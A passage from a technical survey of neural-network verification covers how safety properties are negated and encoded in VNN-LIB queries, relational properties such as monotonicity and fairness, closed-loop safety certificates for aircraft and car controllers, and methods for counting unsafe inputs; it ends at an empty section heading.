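These regions also allow a weaker property, which must hold for at least a stated share of the input set. For example, a network that assigns cars to parking spaces might be required to pick the right space for 90 percent of positions. This is useful information when the full property fails, but the percentage measures the volume of the input set, not how often each input occurs. If the remaining 10 percent contains the positions where cars usually stop, the network may be wrong most of the time.

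Computing exact preimages quickly requires too much computation as networks grow. To handle larger networks, *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) uses randomised decision trees to propose regions, then samples them to estimate how many of their inputs meet the output condition. The guarantee is statistical, so a region that passes may still contain some inputs that violate the condition.

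When a network has only a few physical inputs, a specialist can read a preimage as ranges of distance and speed and judge whether an aircraft could be in that state. For an image network, the preimage is a set of pixel grids, most of them noise, and someone has to work out whether a camera could produce any of them.

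## Encoding the property for a verifier

A requirement describes what a network must do, but a verifier searches for a counterexample, an input on which the network violates the requirement. The file that specifies this search, called a query, therefore has to describe the unsafe set. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the standard query language can only be used to check whether a suitable input exists, so the writer has to negate the requirement by hand.

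### Negating the requirement

Negating a condition reverses every inequality and swaps "and" with "or". A conjunction is a group of inequalities joined by "and". The table shows the negations of four properties of the aircraft networks, where the lowest of five scores determines the choice and ties count as violations.

| Requirement | Unsafe set | Conjunctions |
|---|---|---|
| Never COC (property 3) | COC ≤ WL and COC ≤ WR and COC ≤ SL and COC ≤ SR | 1 |
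| Never a strong turn (property 7) | (SL ≤ COC and SL ≤ WL and SL ≤ WR) or (SR ≤ COC and SR ≤ WL and SR ≤ WR) | 2 |
| Always COC or weak left (property 8) | (WR ≤ COC and WR ≤ WL) or (SL ≤ COC and SL ≤ WL) or (SR ≤ COC and SR ≤ WL) | 3 |
| Always strong right (property 5) | COC ≤ SR or WL ≤ SR or WR ≤ SR or SL ≤ SR | 4 |

The unsafe set has one conjunction for each forbidden label, which compares that label with every permitted one. If k of the m labels are forbidden, there are k conjunctions of m − k inequalities each. "Never c" takes one conjunction however many labels there are, while "always c" takes 999 for a classifier with 1,000 labels.

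A verifier can search each conjunction separately, so property 5 amounts to four queries with one output inequality each. The property holds only if none of the four searches finds a counterexample. If the input set consists of two boxes, the verifier has eight combinations to search. Ladner and colleagues report that the competition's files have this general form, with an "or" of conjunctions for both the inputs and the outputs.

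Some requirements have far longer negations. A label misses the top five of 43 if at least five of the other 42 labels score as high or higher, and there are 850,668 ways to choose those five.

### A query line by line

The standard language for queries is VNN-LIB. The network comes in a separate file, normally in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a common format for trained networks. Here is property 3 in version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, with the scaled limits worked out earlier:

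```
(declare-network acas
  (declare-input X real [1,5])
  (declare-output Y real [1,5]))

(assert (and (>= X[0,0] -0.30354) (<= X[0,0] -0.29855)))
(assert (and (>= X[0,1] -0.00955) (<= X[0,1] 0.00955)))
(assert (and (>= X[0,2] 0.49338) (<= X[0,2] 0.5)))
(assert (and (>= X[0,3] 0.3) (<= X[0,3] 0.5)))
(assert (and (>= X[0,4] 0.3) (<= X[0,4] 0.5)))

(assert (and (<= Y[0,0] Y[0,1]) (<= Y[0,0] Y[0,2])
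             (<= Y[0,0] Y[0,3]) (<= Y[0,0] Y[0,4])))
```

A complete file also needs an opening line with the language version.

The first line names the network. The user matches this name to an ONNX file when starting the verifier, so the query does not specify which of the 45 networks it covers. The next two lines declare the inputs X and the outputs Y, each as one row of five numbers, and these shapes must match the ONNX file. The type `real` lets the verifier ignore the rounding that occurs when the network runs on a computer.

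The five assertions about X describe the input set. Operators come first, so `(>= a b)` means a ≥ b, and indices start at zero, so `X[0,0]` is the distance to the intruder and `X[0,4]` is its speed. Limits on the input set should round outwards, so the lower distance limit is −0.30354. The nearest five-digit value, −0.30353, would leave out the closest two centimetres of the range.

The last assertion is the unsafe set. `Y[0,0]` is the COC score, and the assertion is true when none of the four turns scores lower. For property 5, the input limits change and the last assertion becomes an "or":

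```
(assert (or (<= Y[0,0] Y[0,4]) (<= Y[0,1] Y[0,4])
            (<= Y[0,2] Y[0,4]) (<= Y[0,3] Y[0,4])))
```

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a query as satisfiable if some input makes every assertion true at once. Verifiers report a satisfiable query as "sat" and an unsatisfiable one as "unsat". For a safety property, "sat" means that the verifier found a counterexample, and "unsat" means that the property holds.

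### When the negation goes wrong

Suppose the writer forgets to negate property 3 and asserts that COC scores higher than at least one turn. The verifier then searches for an encounter in which the network satisfies the property. It will find one for almost any reasonable network and return "sat", which looks like a violation. If the network advises COC in every encounter the property covers, the verifier returns "unsat", which looks like a proof of safety.

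The mistake is easy to make because published descriptions of the language differ. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, treat the output constraints as the safe zone, while in the competition these constraints define a counterexample. In the paper's example, a cruise-control network must suggest an acceleration a with −3 ≤ a ≤ 1. A query for the competition's verifiers must instead assert "a < −3 or a > 1". The paper's explanation of the formula also reverses the range to −1 to 3, which would permit more acceleration and less braking.

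Negating the property only partly, by reversing the inequalities but keeping the "and", is more dangerous. The query then requires an acceleration that is both below −3 and above 1. No number satisfies this, so the verifier correctly returns "unsat" for every network.

Testing the encoding on networks with a known answer catches these errors. Setting all the weights in the last layer to zero makes the outputs equal to the biases, whatever the input. For property 3, biases of 0 for COC and 1 for each turn should give "sat", and biases of 1 for COC and 0 for each turn should give "unsat". When the unsafe set contains an "or", each part needs its own test. Property 5 therefore needs four networks, each with a different advisory scoring lower than strong right and the other three scoring higher.

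### Moving a condition into the network

Some verifiers accept only simple output conditions, and some conditions need calculations that the query language lacks. In both cases, the specification writer can add layers to the end of the network that do the calculation, then put a simple bound on the result.

Any combination of linear inequalities can become a single number compared with zero. Write each inequality in the form a ≥ 0. Two of them hold together exactly when the smaller of a and b is at least zero, and at least one of them holds exactly when the larger is. Both can be computed with a ReLU:

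min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b)

max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a)

If a exceeds b, the first formula subtracts the excess and leaves b. Otherwise it subtracts nothing and leaves a. Bunel and colleagues used this kind of reduction in 2018.

Take the car whose steering angle s must not reach 10 degrees while its speed v is 8 metres per second or more. With a = s − 10 and b = v − 8, the added layers compute

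z = (s − 10) − ReLU(s − v − 2)

and the query asserts z ≥ 0. Steering 2 degrees at 17 metres per second gives z = −8, and 30 degrees at 3 metres per second gives −5, so both are safe. Their midpoint, 16 degrees at 10 metres per second, gives 2 and is unsafe. Only the sign of z has a meaning, because the calculation mixes degrees with metres per second.

Longer conditions can be encoded by repeating this step. The top-five requirement for 43 labels, whose negation had 850,668 parts, can be checked by comparing the label's score with the fifth-highest score among its 42 rivals. That score can be found by passing through the list five times, each time moving the highest remaining score to the end. This takes 195 comparisons, each with one min and one max, and leaves a query with a single inequality. The query is still difficult, because the verifier now has to handle a few hundred extra ReLU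 operations.

Ladner and colleagues describe a verifier, Agate, that performs this kind of conversion itself, merging the network and the query into one network. The version in the 2026 competition could not read strict inequalities. For tools with this limitation, the writer can replace y > 1.5 with y ≥ 1.5 in the unsafe set. This enlarges the set slightly, so a proof that the network avoids it also covers the original set.

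An added output can also restrict the inputs. If an input x must be exactly 0 or 1, the added output can be x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero at both values and positive in between (for example, 0.03 at x = 0.97). A query that requires this output to be at most zero therefore excludes the values in between. The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark uses an output of this kind for networks with up to 100 yes-or-no inputs. Its designer built the networks from logic puzzles with known answers, so the benchmark can reveal verifiers that answer incorrectly.

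### Bounds that depend on the input

In the taxiing benchmark LinearizeNN, the network's output must stay close to a linear function of its inputs. The benchmark's designers considered this impossible to state in VNN-LIB, so they added a skip connection that carries a copy of the inputs past the other layers, and another linear layer that combines the copy with the network's original output.

For a single input x, suppose the output y must stay within 0.1 of 2x + 1. The added layer computes z = y − 2x − 1, and the unsafe set is "z < −0.1 or z > 0.1". The limits are now constants, so this is an ordinary output predicate on the extended network. But the coefficients 2 and 1 are stored in the network file, so someone who reviews only the query can see the limits on z but not how z is defined.

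The grammar of version 2.0 lets the writer state such a bound directly, because an assertion can mix inputs and outputs. The upper half of the unsafe set becomes

```
(assert (> Y[0,0] (+ (* 2.0 X[0,0]) 1.1)))
```

It is less clear whether version 1.0 allowed this. Ladner and colleagues say it could not express linear arithmetic, while Roy and colleagues say both versions provide the same arithmetic operations. Version 1.0 had no formal definition that could settle the question.

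### Power-grid constraints

The ml4acopf benchmark needs more than linear arithmetic. Its networks predict settings for a power grid from the demand for electricity, and the settings have to obey the physics of the grid and the limits of its equipment. For example, on a line without losses, the power flow is

V1 · V2 · sin(θ1 − θ2) / X

where V1 and V2 are the voltages at the two ends, θ1 and θ2 are their phase angles, and X is the line's reactance. VNN-LIB has no sine function, and version 2.0 offers only addition, subtraction and multiplication.

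The designers therefore attached a second component that takes the predicted settings and computes how far they violate each constraint. The constraints cover the power balance at each junction, the load on each line, the output of each generator and the voltages. The verifier then only has to check whether a violation can exceed its tolerance.

The drawback is that the verifier must handle a network with sines, cosines, squares and sigmoids. All thirteen tools in the 2026 competition entered the aircraft benchmark, but only nine entered ml4acopf.

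Adding layers also makes the verified file differ from the deployed one. If the added layers all come after the original output, a reviewer can remove them and compare the rest with the deployed network. The added layers need testing, because a sign error in a layer that computes a violation has the same effect as a sign error in the query.

Replacing the network is riskier. A learned database index, for instance, can be a tree of small networks in which the first one's output determines which one runs next. Because this switch was awkward or impossible for verifiers to handle, the NN4Sys benchmark uses one larger network trained to do the same job, and a proof about that network does not cover the tree.

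### From version 1.0 to version 2.0

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB was simple enough for the competition to adopt, but nobody had written down its exact grammar. According to Roy and colleagues, verifiers therefore accepted incompatible variants. The rules that Demarchi and colleagues describe allow the pixel in row 2, column 5 of a 28 by 28 image, counting from zero, to be named either by its row and column or by the running number 61. The files are also long. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB, because each of the 792 inputs needs its own limits.

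Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version in December 2025, and Roy and colleagues published its theory in May 2026. Besides a full grammar, it has several new features:

- A query can declare several networks, or several copies of one network, and a network can have several inputs and outputs.
- A query can refer to values in inner layers. A writer could use this to state an activation pattern as part of the input condition.
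- Every variable has a number type, such as `float32` or `int32`, and both sides of a comparison must have the same type. The number 0.5 is not a valid `int32`, for example.
- A formal semantics defines, for each query and set of networks, what "satisfiable" means.

Roy and colleagues also wrote the whole standard in Agda, a language in which a computer checks definitions and proofs. This rules out contradictions between the grammar, the types and the semantics. The Agda version does not check any verifier's code, but developers can use it as a basis for doing so.

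The semantics also depends on the network file. ONNX has no formal semantics, and Cordeiro and colleagues note that its documentation explains convolution, the central operation of most image networks, in a single sentence. VNN-LIB 2.0 therefore lists what a network format must define and builds on that list, so a new ONNX release does not require a new version of VNN-LIB. A recorded proof should include both the ONNX and VNN-LIB version numbers.

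The type checker misses some mistakes. VNN-LIB matches declared inputs to those in the ONNX file by order, not name, so a query that swaps two inputs of the same shape and type passes the check. Version 2.0 has "and" and "or" but still no "not", so the writer has to work out the negation.

### The embedding gap

Because of the embedding gap, a sentence about an intruder 1,500 feet away becomes a query about the number −0.30353. Cordeiro and colleagues divide a full safety argument into three claims. For the aircraft networks, they are roughly as follows:

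1. The network's scores satisfy the output predicate for every scaled input in the set.
2. If so, the whole calculation, from feet and radians to an advisory, satisfies the written requirement.
3. If that calculation satisfies the requirement, the program that uses the advisory is safe in the intended sense.

A verifier proves only the first claim, because the second depends on the scaling formula and the rule for choosing an advisory, neither of which is in the query. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) adds that the scaling often isn't in the network file either, because separate software applies it before the network runs.

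Scaling is harder to follow when a condition combines inputs. Suppose a requirement covers head-on encounters in which the two speeds add up to at least 1,900 feet per second. The ownship's speed is 1,100·x4 + 650 and the intruder's is 1,200·x5 + 600, where x4 and x5 are the scaled inputs. The condition becomes

1,100·x4 + 1,200·x5 ≥ 650

and few reviewers would recognise it as a closing speed.

Vehicle and CAISAR let people write the requirement itself and generate the queries from it. In Vehicle, the condition that a classifier f gives image x the label i takes one line, however many labels there are:

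```
advises x i = forall j . j != i => f x ! i > f x ! j
```

It means the score of i exceeds the score of every other label j. Both languages can also apply a property to every image in a data file, which saves writing a separate query for each.

| Language | What the writer states | Who negates it | How scaling enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNN-LIB 1.0 | The unsafe set | The writer | The writer converts each limit |
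| VNN-LIB 2.0 | The unsafe set | The writer | The writer converts each limit |
| CAISAR | The requirement | The software | The writer gives the formula, and CAISAR can build it into the network |
| Vehicle | The requirement | The software | The writer gives the formula, and Vehicle converts the limits |

CAISAR extends Why3, an established platform for proving programs correct. When a specification contains a calculation that verifiers cannot read, CAISAR edits the network to include it, automating the addition of layers described above. For example, subtracting an offset and dividing by a scale can be done by a linear layer in front of the network, so the query's limits can stay in feet. Alberti and colleagues report that CAISAR can pass the results to nine verification tools.

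Vehicle connects to far fewer verifiers, but it can export a proved property to Agda, where someone can use it to prove the third claim, about the surrounding program. Its types also include array sizes, so before any verifier runs, the compiler can reject a specification that gives a network the wrong number of inputs.

In their comparison, Cordeiro and colleagues credit only Vehicle with addressing the embedding gap, while Alberti and colleagues say that CAISAR bridges it. The two groups may disagree partly about where the gap ends. CAISAR can carry a scaling formula from the specification to the verifier, which helps with the second claim, and Vehicle also provides a route to the third. Neither tool can check whether the scaling formula is right.

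### Which verifiers accept version 2.0

The 2026 competition offered all 24 benchmarks in its regular track in both versions of VNN-LIB. Four of the six in its extended track came only in version 2.0. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools handled most version 2.0 files and fell back on version 1.0 when they met something unfamiliar. The tools' own descriptions and entries give a more detailed picture:

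| Evidence from the 2026 competition | Tools |
|---|---|
| Entered all four benchmarks that require 2.0 | α,β-CROWN, n2v, PyRAT, SuperSimple, vibecheck |
| Entered two of the four | CORA |
| Entered none of the four, but its description mentions 2.0 input | Agate |
| Entered only benchmarks available in both versions | ACT, Bright, NeuralSAT, nnenum, NNV |
| Description mentions only 1.0 input | SobolBox |

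A tool can enter a benchmark without solving it, and the tools in the fourth row may still read version 2.0. PyRAT's developers are the most specific, saying they added support for several inputs, several networks and more complex properties. The organisers want to use only version 2.0 in the next competition.

A verifier can conform to version 2.0 of the standard without supporting all of it. For instance, it can support only single networks, as long as it reports this limit when another program queries it. VNN-LIB maintains a database of these reports that users can search by the arithmetic and network operations they need. Before relying on an uncommon feature, a writer can look up the verifier there and then run the constant-network tests on it.

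## Requirements that one output cannot decide

An output predicate applies to one run of a network at a time, but some requirements can fail even when each run looks acceptable on its own. Suppose a network predicts that an aircraft needs 1,500 metres to brake from 60 metres per second and 1,400 metres to brake from 62. Either prediction could be reasonable alone, but together they violate the requirement that the predicted braking distance must not decrease as speed increases, all else being equal.

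A predicate on a single output cannot express a requirement that compares runs with each other. It also cannot express what happens over a series of runs, such as whether two aircraft eventually collide, or how often a network fails. Engineers have workarounds for all of these limits, but each needs either more computation or more knowledge of the world outside the network.

### Why no output predicate expresses monotonicity

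A network with one input and one output is monotone, in the sense used here, if raising the input never lowers the output. Take two networks that each consist of a single linear layer, with inputs from 0 to 1:

f(x) = x and g(x) = 1 − x

The network f is monotone and g is not, since g(0.2) = 0.8 and g(0.6) = 0.4. Both have the same output set, the interval from 0 to 1, so on this input set they satisfy the same output predicates.

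A property restricted to a smaller set of inputs can distinguish f from g. The property "if x ≤ 0.1, then y ≤ 0.5" accepts f and rejects g, but it also rejects the monotone network that always outputs 0.8. If a specification consists of conditions on single runs, even conditions that mention the input, and it accepts every monotone network, then it also accepts g, which is not monotone. At any input a, g outputs 1 − a. The constant network that outputs 1 − a everywhere is monotone and has the same output at a, so the specification must allow that output there. This holds for every a, so the specification allows every run of g.

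### Running copies side by side

A counterexample to monotonicity is a pair of inputs, so the usual workaround is to verify a larger network that contains two copies of the original. The larger network takes the pair (x, x′) and outputs (f(x), f(x′)), so an ordinary output predicate can compare the two runs. Computer scientists call this self-composition, and they call requirements that compare runs relational properties or hyperproperties.

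Boetius and Leue generalize this in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) by placing the copies between two auxiliary networks. The first takes a point from a simple box and produces the inputs to compare. The second takes those inputs and the copies' outputs and, like the added layers in the previous section, reduces the requirement to a single number that must never be negative. The person writing the specification builds both auxiliary networks by hand instead of training them, so they represent the requirement exactly.

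For braking distance, the front network could take two speeds, a and b, and one value for each of the other inputs. It passes min(a, b) to one copy and max(a, b) to the other, and gives both copies the same aircraft weight, wind and slope. The network after the copies subtracts the distance predicted for the lower speed from the distance predicted for the higher speed. In VNN-LIB 2.0, a query can declare two copies directly, which can make the auxiliary networks unnecessary.

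The two runs must share every input except the one that rises, but Boetius and Leue's printed formula for monotonicity omits this condition. Applied to braking distance, the formula would cover two aircraft with the same speed and different weights, in either order. Each predicted distance would have to be at least as large as the other, so the two would have to be equal. A network could satisfy the formula only if its output depended on no input except speed.

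Self-composition makes the verifier's search larger because it duplicates the network. Two copies of an aircraft network with 300 ReLU neurons have 600 neurons in total, which raises the number of on-off combinations from 2^300 to 2^600. Verifiers can rule out most of these without checking each one. Boetius and Leue did not test their method experimentally.

### Fairness between individuals

A bank may require that its network's decision on a loan not depend on the applicant's gender. Bollig states this requirement by comparing two applicants, who must receive the same label if they agree on everything except a chosen set of sensitive features. Boetius and Leue check a version with one sensitive attribute by running one copy of the network for each value of that attribute, so ten age bands need ten copies.

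A network satisfies this condition trivially if the bank never gives it the sensitive attribute, but it may still disadvantage the same people through a related feature such as their postcode. Boetius and Leue consider the condition too simple for real fairness and use it mainly as a test case.

A broader principle is to treat similar people similarly. But if applicants whose incomes differ by one euro count as similar, no network that approves some applicants and refuses others based on income can always comply, because the decision has to change at some income. Robustness requirements have the same difficulty.

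### Robustness over all inputs

Local robustness covers only inputs close to one given input. A natural way to extend it to all inputs is to require that any two inputs within a distance ε of each other receive the same label, but only a classifier that gives every input the same label can satisfy this requirement.

Suppose inputs range from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1. The inputs 0 and 0.1 must share a label, as must 0.1 and 0.2, and so on up to 1. Similar chains connect every pair of inputs, so all inputs must share one label. For images, a chain of small changes leads from a stop sign to a speed limit sign through blends of the two. Any useful classifier therefore violates the requirement at its decision boundaries, where the label changes.

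Boetius and Leue encode three weaker requirements that a useful classifier can meet. In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024), Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues propose a weaker requirement based on the classifier's confidence.

| Repair | What must hold for two inputs | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded scores | If they are within ε, no score differs by more than δ | A change of label where two scores are close |
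| Lipschitz bound | No score differs by more than K times the distance between them | A change of label where two scores are close |
| Reject label | If they are within ε, they share a label or the network rejects at least one | A network that rejects everything |
| Confidence | If they are within ε and the confidence at one exceeds κ, they share a label | A network that is never confident |

With a reject label, the classifier must leave a gap between the regions of any two ordinary labels. If the regions for "stop" and "yield" are more than ε apart and the network rejects everything between them, then no two inputs within ε of each other can be labeled "stop" and "yield". The network can also reject images of pure noise, for which robustness hardly matters.

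The confidence condition does not apply at the boundary, because a network with two labels has a confidence of only 0.5 there. With κ = 0.9, the condition applies only where one score exceeds the other by more than about 2.20. A network therefore satisfies it for ε = 0.1 if the difference between its scores changes by at most about 22 per unit of distance.

However, dividing all the scores by 1,000 leaves every label unchanged but brings the confidence close to 0.5 everywhere, so the condition holds automatically. Anyone relying on it should therefore also check what share of realistic inputs have confidence above κ.

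### How well verifiers handle comparisons

If a verifier treats two copies of a network as unrelated, it cannot use the fact that their inputs are close. For example, if each copy's output lies between 0 and 1, the verifier can conclude only that the outputs differ by at most 1, even if nearby inputs never produce outputs more than 0.01 apart.

RaVeN, a verifier, therefore also tracks the difference between the two copies of the network at every neuron. A ReLU never enlarges a difference or reverses its sign. For example, if a neuron in one copy receives 0.3 more than its counterpart, its output is at most 0.3 higher and never lower. When the sign of the difference is unknown, RaVeN has to use looser bounds and may report a violation that does not exist.

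Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, reduce these false alarms by splitting the problem into cases. Their tool, SABRE, picks a neuron and considers positive and negative differences between its values in the two copies separately. It keeps splitting until it has proved every case, found a real counterexample or run out of time. Ordinary verifiers instead split on whether a neuron in one copy is on or off. In a tiny example, splitting on the difference narrowed the output difference to between −0.067 and 0.15, while splitting on a single neuron left it between −0.15 and 0.15.

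The tests of the bounded-score condition covered 817 problems, with time limits from seven minutes to two hours. SABRE runs RaVeN first, so the last two columns count only the problems that RaVeN could not solve. The last column shows results for the better of two methods that split on single neurons.

| Networks | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by splitting differences | Added by splitting single neurons |
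|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 |
| Digits, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 54 | 27 |
| Digits, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 27 | 8 |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 158 | 10 | 23 | 31 |
| Road signs | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 |

SABRE and RaVeN together solved 319 problems, or 39 percent. Splitting on differences worked worse on the colour photographs, mainly when the two inputs had to be very close. At the smallest distance it added 5 solutions, while splitting on single neurons added 16. SABRE can also fail to settle a problem however long it runs, because knowing the sign of a difference still leaves a range of possible values.

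The aircraft problems use the operating ranges from the original benchmark. For images, both inputs must lie in a small ball around one chosen image, where each pixel can change by at most 12 on a scale of 256. Fukuda and colleagues call the property global robustness, but on images it covers no more of the input space than local robustness. It differs by comparing any two points in the ball, not just each point with the centre.

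### What linear real arithmetic can express

Bollig gives a general language for comparisons. Linear real arithmetic consists of linear inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not", together with the phrases "for all" and "there exists". Bollig adds a statement of the form "network N turns x into y", which a formula can use several times and for several networks. Besides fairness and robustness, the language can express these requirements:

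- Two networks give the same label to every input in a set, so a smaller one can replace a larger one.
- Reordering the inputs does not change the output, as when a network predicts a group's votes from a list of its members' ages.
- For every possible output, there exists an input that produces it.

The last of these does not compare a fixed number of runs, so copies alone do not express it. Bollig proves that a computer can always determine whether such a sentence is true for ReLU networks, because each network translates into linear real arithmetic without becoming much longer. In practice, the computation may take far too long.

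A good formulation can reduce the number of checks. Ten inputs have 3,628,800 possible orders, and Bollig's formula lists all of them. If the requirement covers all real inputs, it is enough to check that swapping the first two inputs and moving the first input to the end each leave the output unchanged, because repeating these two moves produces every other order.

The language cannot multiply two variables, and it has no exponentials, so softmax needs an approximation. It also cannot describe a probability or an unlimited series of steps.

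### Safe steps that lead to a collision

Suppose an aircraft's network must never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead, and it alternates every second between advising a weak left turn and a weak right turn. Every output satisfies the predicate, yet the aircraft flies almost straight into the intruder. The system is a closed loop in which each output changes the next input, and the requirement to avoid a collision applies to the whole flight.

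Bak and Tran looked for such failures in the ACAS Xu networks in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022). They assumed favourable conditions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys each advisory instantly, and an intruder that flies straight. Their method rounds the positions and speeds to a grid and works backwards from collisions to check whether a safe starting point can lead to one. They found encounters in which the original networks, without any rounding, also led to a collision. The proofs about single advisories are still true, but they do not show that the aircraft stay apart.

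### Certificates for lasting safety

One way to prove safety for an unlimited time is to find a quantity that stays on the right side of zero. Consider a car approaching a wall, with distance d in metres and speed v in metres per second. If the brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, it needs v²/10 metres to stop. Define

B(d, v) = d − v²/10

which is the distance left over after an emergency stop. A certificate of safety consists of two conditions on every state s:

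1. If B(s) ≥ 0, then the car has not hit the wall.
2. If B(s) ≥ 0 and the car follows the network's command for one step, then B is still at least 0.

If the car starts with B ≥ 0, then by induction the second condition keeps B ≥ 0 at every step, so the first condition rules out a collision at every step.

At 50 metres and 20 metres per second, B is 10. If the network brakes fully for a second, the car is 32.5 metres from the wall at 15 metres per second, and B is still 10. If the network lets the car roll for that second, the car is 30 metres away at 20 metres per second, and B is −10. The car has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time, so checking the certificate reveals the mistake at the step where the network makes it.

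The verification competition's cersyve benchmark contains problems of this kind, in which the certificate is a neural network. The verifier has to check the two conditions for the controller, the certificate and a model of the motion together. If that model is inaccurate, the proof may not hold for the real system. For example, on a wet road where the brakes achieve only 3 metres per second every second, a car at B = 0 hits the wall.

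### Envelopes that experts have already proved safe

For some systems, control engineers have already proved which actions are safe in each state. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer reuse such proofs in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. Their method, VerSAILLE, starts from a control envelope, which lists the allowed actions for each state. In their cruise-control example, full braking is always allowed, while coasting or accelerating is allowed only when the distance and relative speed meet certain conditions. A computer-checked proof shows that a car that stays within the envelope never hits the car in front.

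VerSAILLE then generates a property of the network alone. For every state covered by the safety proof, the network must output an acceleration that the envelope allows. If a verifier proves this, the guarantee carries over to the network for an unlimited time. A requirement about a whole journey becomes a condition on single runs of the network again, because the envelope's proof covers what happens next.

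The generated condition relates outputs to inputs and usually contains products such as v², which ordinary verifiers cannot handle. Teuber and colleagues therefore built a second method, Mosaic, which replaces each curved limit with conservative linear ones and passes the result to an ordinary verifier. When the verifier reports a counterexample, Mosaic finds the surrounding region in which the network is linear and checks the original curved condition there exactly. It also avoids examining the same inputs repeatedly. For one aircraft task, a simple rewriting of the condition could produce up to 39 trillion queries, while Mosaic needed about 19,000.

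They applied both methods to networks that advise aircraft to climb or descend, with a separate network for each previous advisory. The intruder flies level, and a near mid-air collision means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The networks for the previous advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed. The other six failed, each with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples. In one case, the network reversed a previous advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute to a descent at the same rate, and a near mid-air collision followed six seconds later.

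The two positive results have limits. Teuber and colleagues left out "clear of conflict" advisories, and they found counterexamples for the two networks that passed when the intruder was climbing or descending. A flight can also switch from a network that passed to one that failed, which ends the guarantee. The largest networks they verified had 270 ReLU neurons. They report that comparable work on unlimited-time safety handled at most 30, and that the confidence-based comparisons of Athavale and colleagues handled 100.

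### Proofs for a limited time

Without an envelope or certificate, a tool can calculate a set containing every state the system could reach over a fixed period. At each step, it encloses the network's possible outputs, then the resulting motion. Any excess in the enclosure carries over to the next step and can grow until the result is useless.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four such tools performed on 12 benchmarks. All the controllers had at most about a thousand neurons. The results were almost the same as in 2025, although one tool had become much faster. All four tools verified a cruise-control benchmark in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds. The proof covers only the five seconds after the car in front brakes, so it does not rule out a later collision.

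The VerticalCAS benchmark uses a smaller version of the climb-and-descend networks. The descending aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above the intruder and must stay more than 100 feet above or below it for ten seconds. The pilot can choose how strongly to respond to most advisories, so the tools checked two cases, in which the pilot always chooses the middle response or always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder.

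| Initial descent, feet per second | Middle response | Worst response |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 | Violated | Violated |

The result at 22.5 feet per second therefore depends on the pilot as well as the network. The violations at higher speeds are not good evidence against the network. At 28.5 feet per second, the aircraft are within 100 feet of each other vertically after two seconds, even if the strongest climb the benchmark allows begins immediately. The same is true at 25.5 feet per second for some starting heights, so no controller could satisfy the condition in these cases. The aircraft also start 25 seconds apart horizontally, so a breach of the vertical limit in the first ten seconds is not yet a near collision.

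Assumptions about timing can also change the verdict. Three tools assumed that a network updates its command every 0.05 seconds, and proved that it brings a pendulum into the required range. The fourth tool can only model a network that reacts continuously, and under that assumption the pendulum misses the range. Both results are correct under their assumptions, but only one assumption matches the intended controller.

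Sometimes a tool succeeds only on a smaller set of starting states. One tool is listed as successful on the task of balancing a pole on a cart, but it reduced each of the four starting ranges to 40 percent of its width, so its proof covers less than 3 percent of the original set by volume. On a spacecraft docking task, no tool succeeded with the full set. The speed limit in that task depends on the distance to the other craft, and the fastest starting states can be within 2 percent of the limit, so an enclosure that is slightly too large can include states that exceed it.

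### Requirements about how often a network fails

Whether a network fails at most once in a million runs depends on how often each input occurs, so this requirement is not a condition on any one run or pair of runs. The small network that returns the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1 violates y ≤ 0.9 on 19 percent of its input square. But if each number exceeds 0.9 only once in two million runs, the network fails about once in a million.

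The unit used to state a failure rate also matters. A controller that runs once a second and fails once in a million runs will fail about once every 12 days of operation. Its failures may also cluster, because each input usually resembles the last. A requirement per flight or per hour is often closer to what people care about, but checking it requires a model of the closed loop.

### Counting unsafe inputs

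The simplest frequency to calculate is the share of the input set that violates a predicate, which treats all inputs as equally likely. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* calls this the violation rate and gives an exact method for computing it. A verifier searches a box of inputs for an unsafe input and then for a safe one. If it finds only one kind, the whole box is labeled as that kind. If it finds both, the method cuts the box in half and repeats the search on each half. On a toy network with two inputs, each rounded to two decimals, this gave 8,951 unsafe points out of 10,201, or 87.7 percent.

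Exact counting quickly becomes too slow. It took more than three hours for networks with two inputs and 64 hidden neurons, and with five inputs it had not finished after 24 hours. The problem is #P-complete, which makes a fast general method very unlikely.

The same paper therefore proposes CountingProVe, a method for estimating the count. It samples some unsafe inputs, cuts the box so that about half of them lie on each side, and keeps one side at random. After several cuts, the remaining box is small enough that its unsafe inputs can be counted exactly. Doubling that count once for each cut gives an estimate for the original box that is correct on average, even if the cuts were uneven.

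The method multiplies each estimate by 2^−β, for a small β, and keeps the smallest result from t attempts as a lower limit that is rarely too high. Each result exceeds the true rate with probability at most 2^−β, so the smallest exceeds it with probability at most 2^−βt. With β = 0.02 and t = 350, this is 2^−7, or less than 1 percent. Counting safe inputs in the same way gives an upper limit.

For property 2 of the aircraft networks, this method gave a range of 2.35 to 5.22 percent for network 2,7 and 0.45 to 5.01 percent for network 2,1. Each range took about four hours to compute, and neither is precise enough to support a claim about one failure in a million.

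### Estimates from random samples

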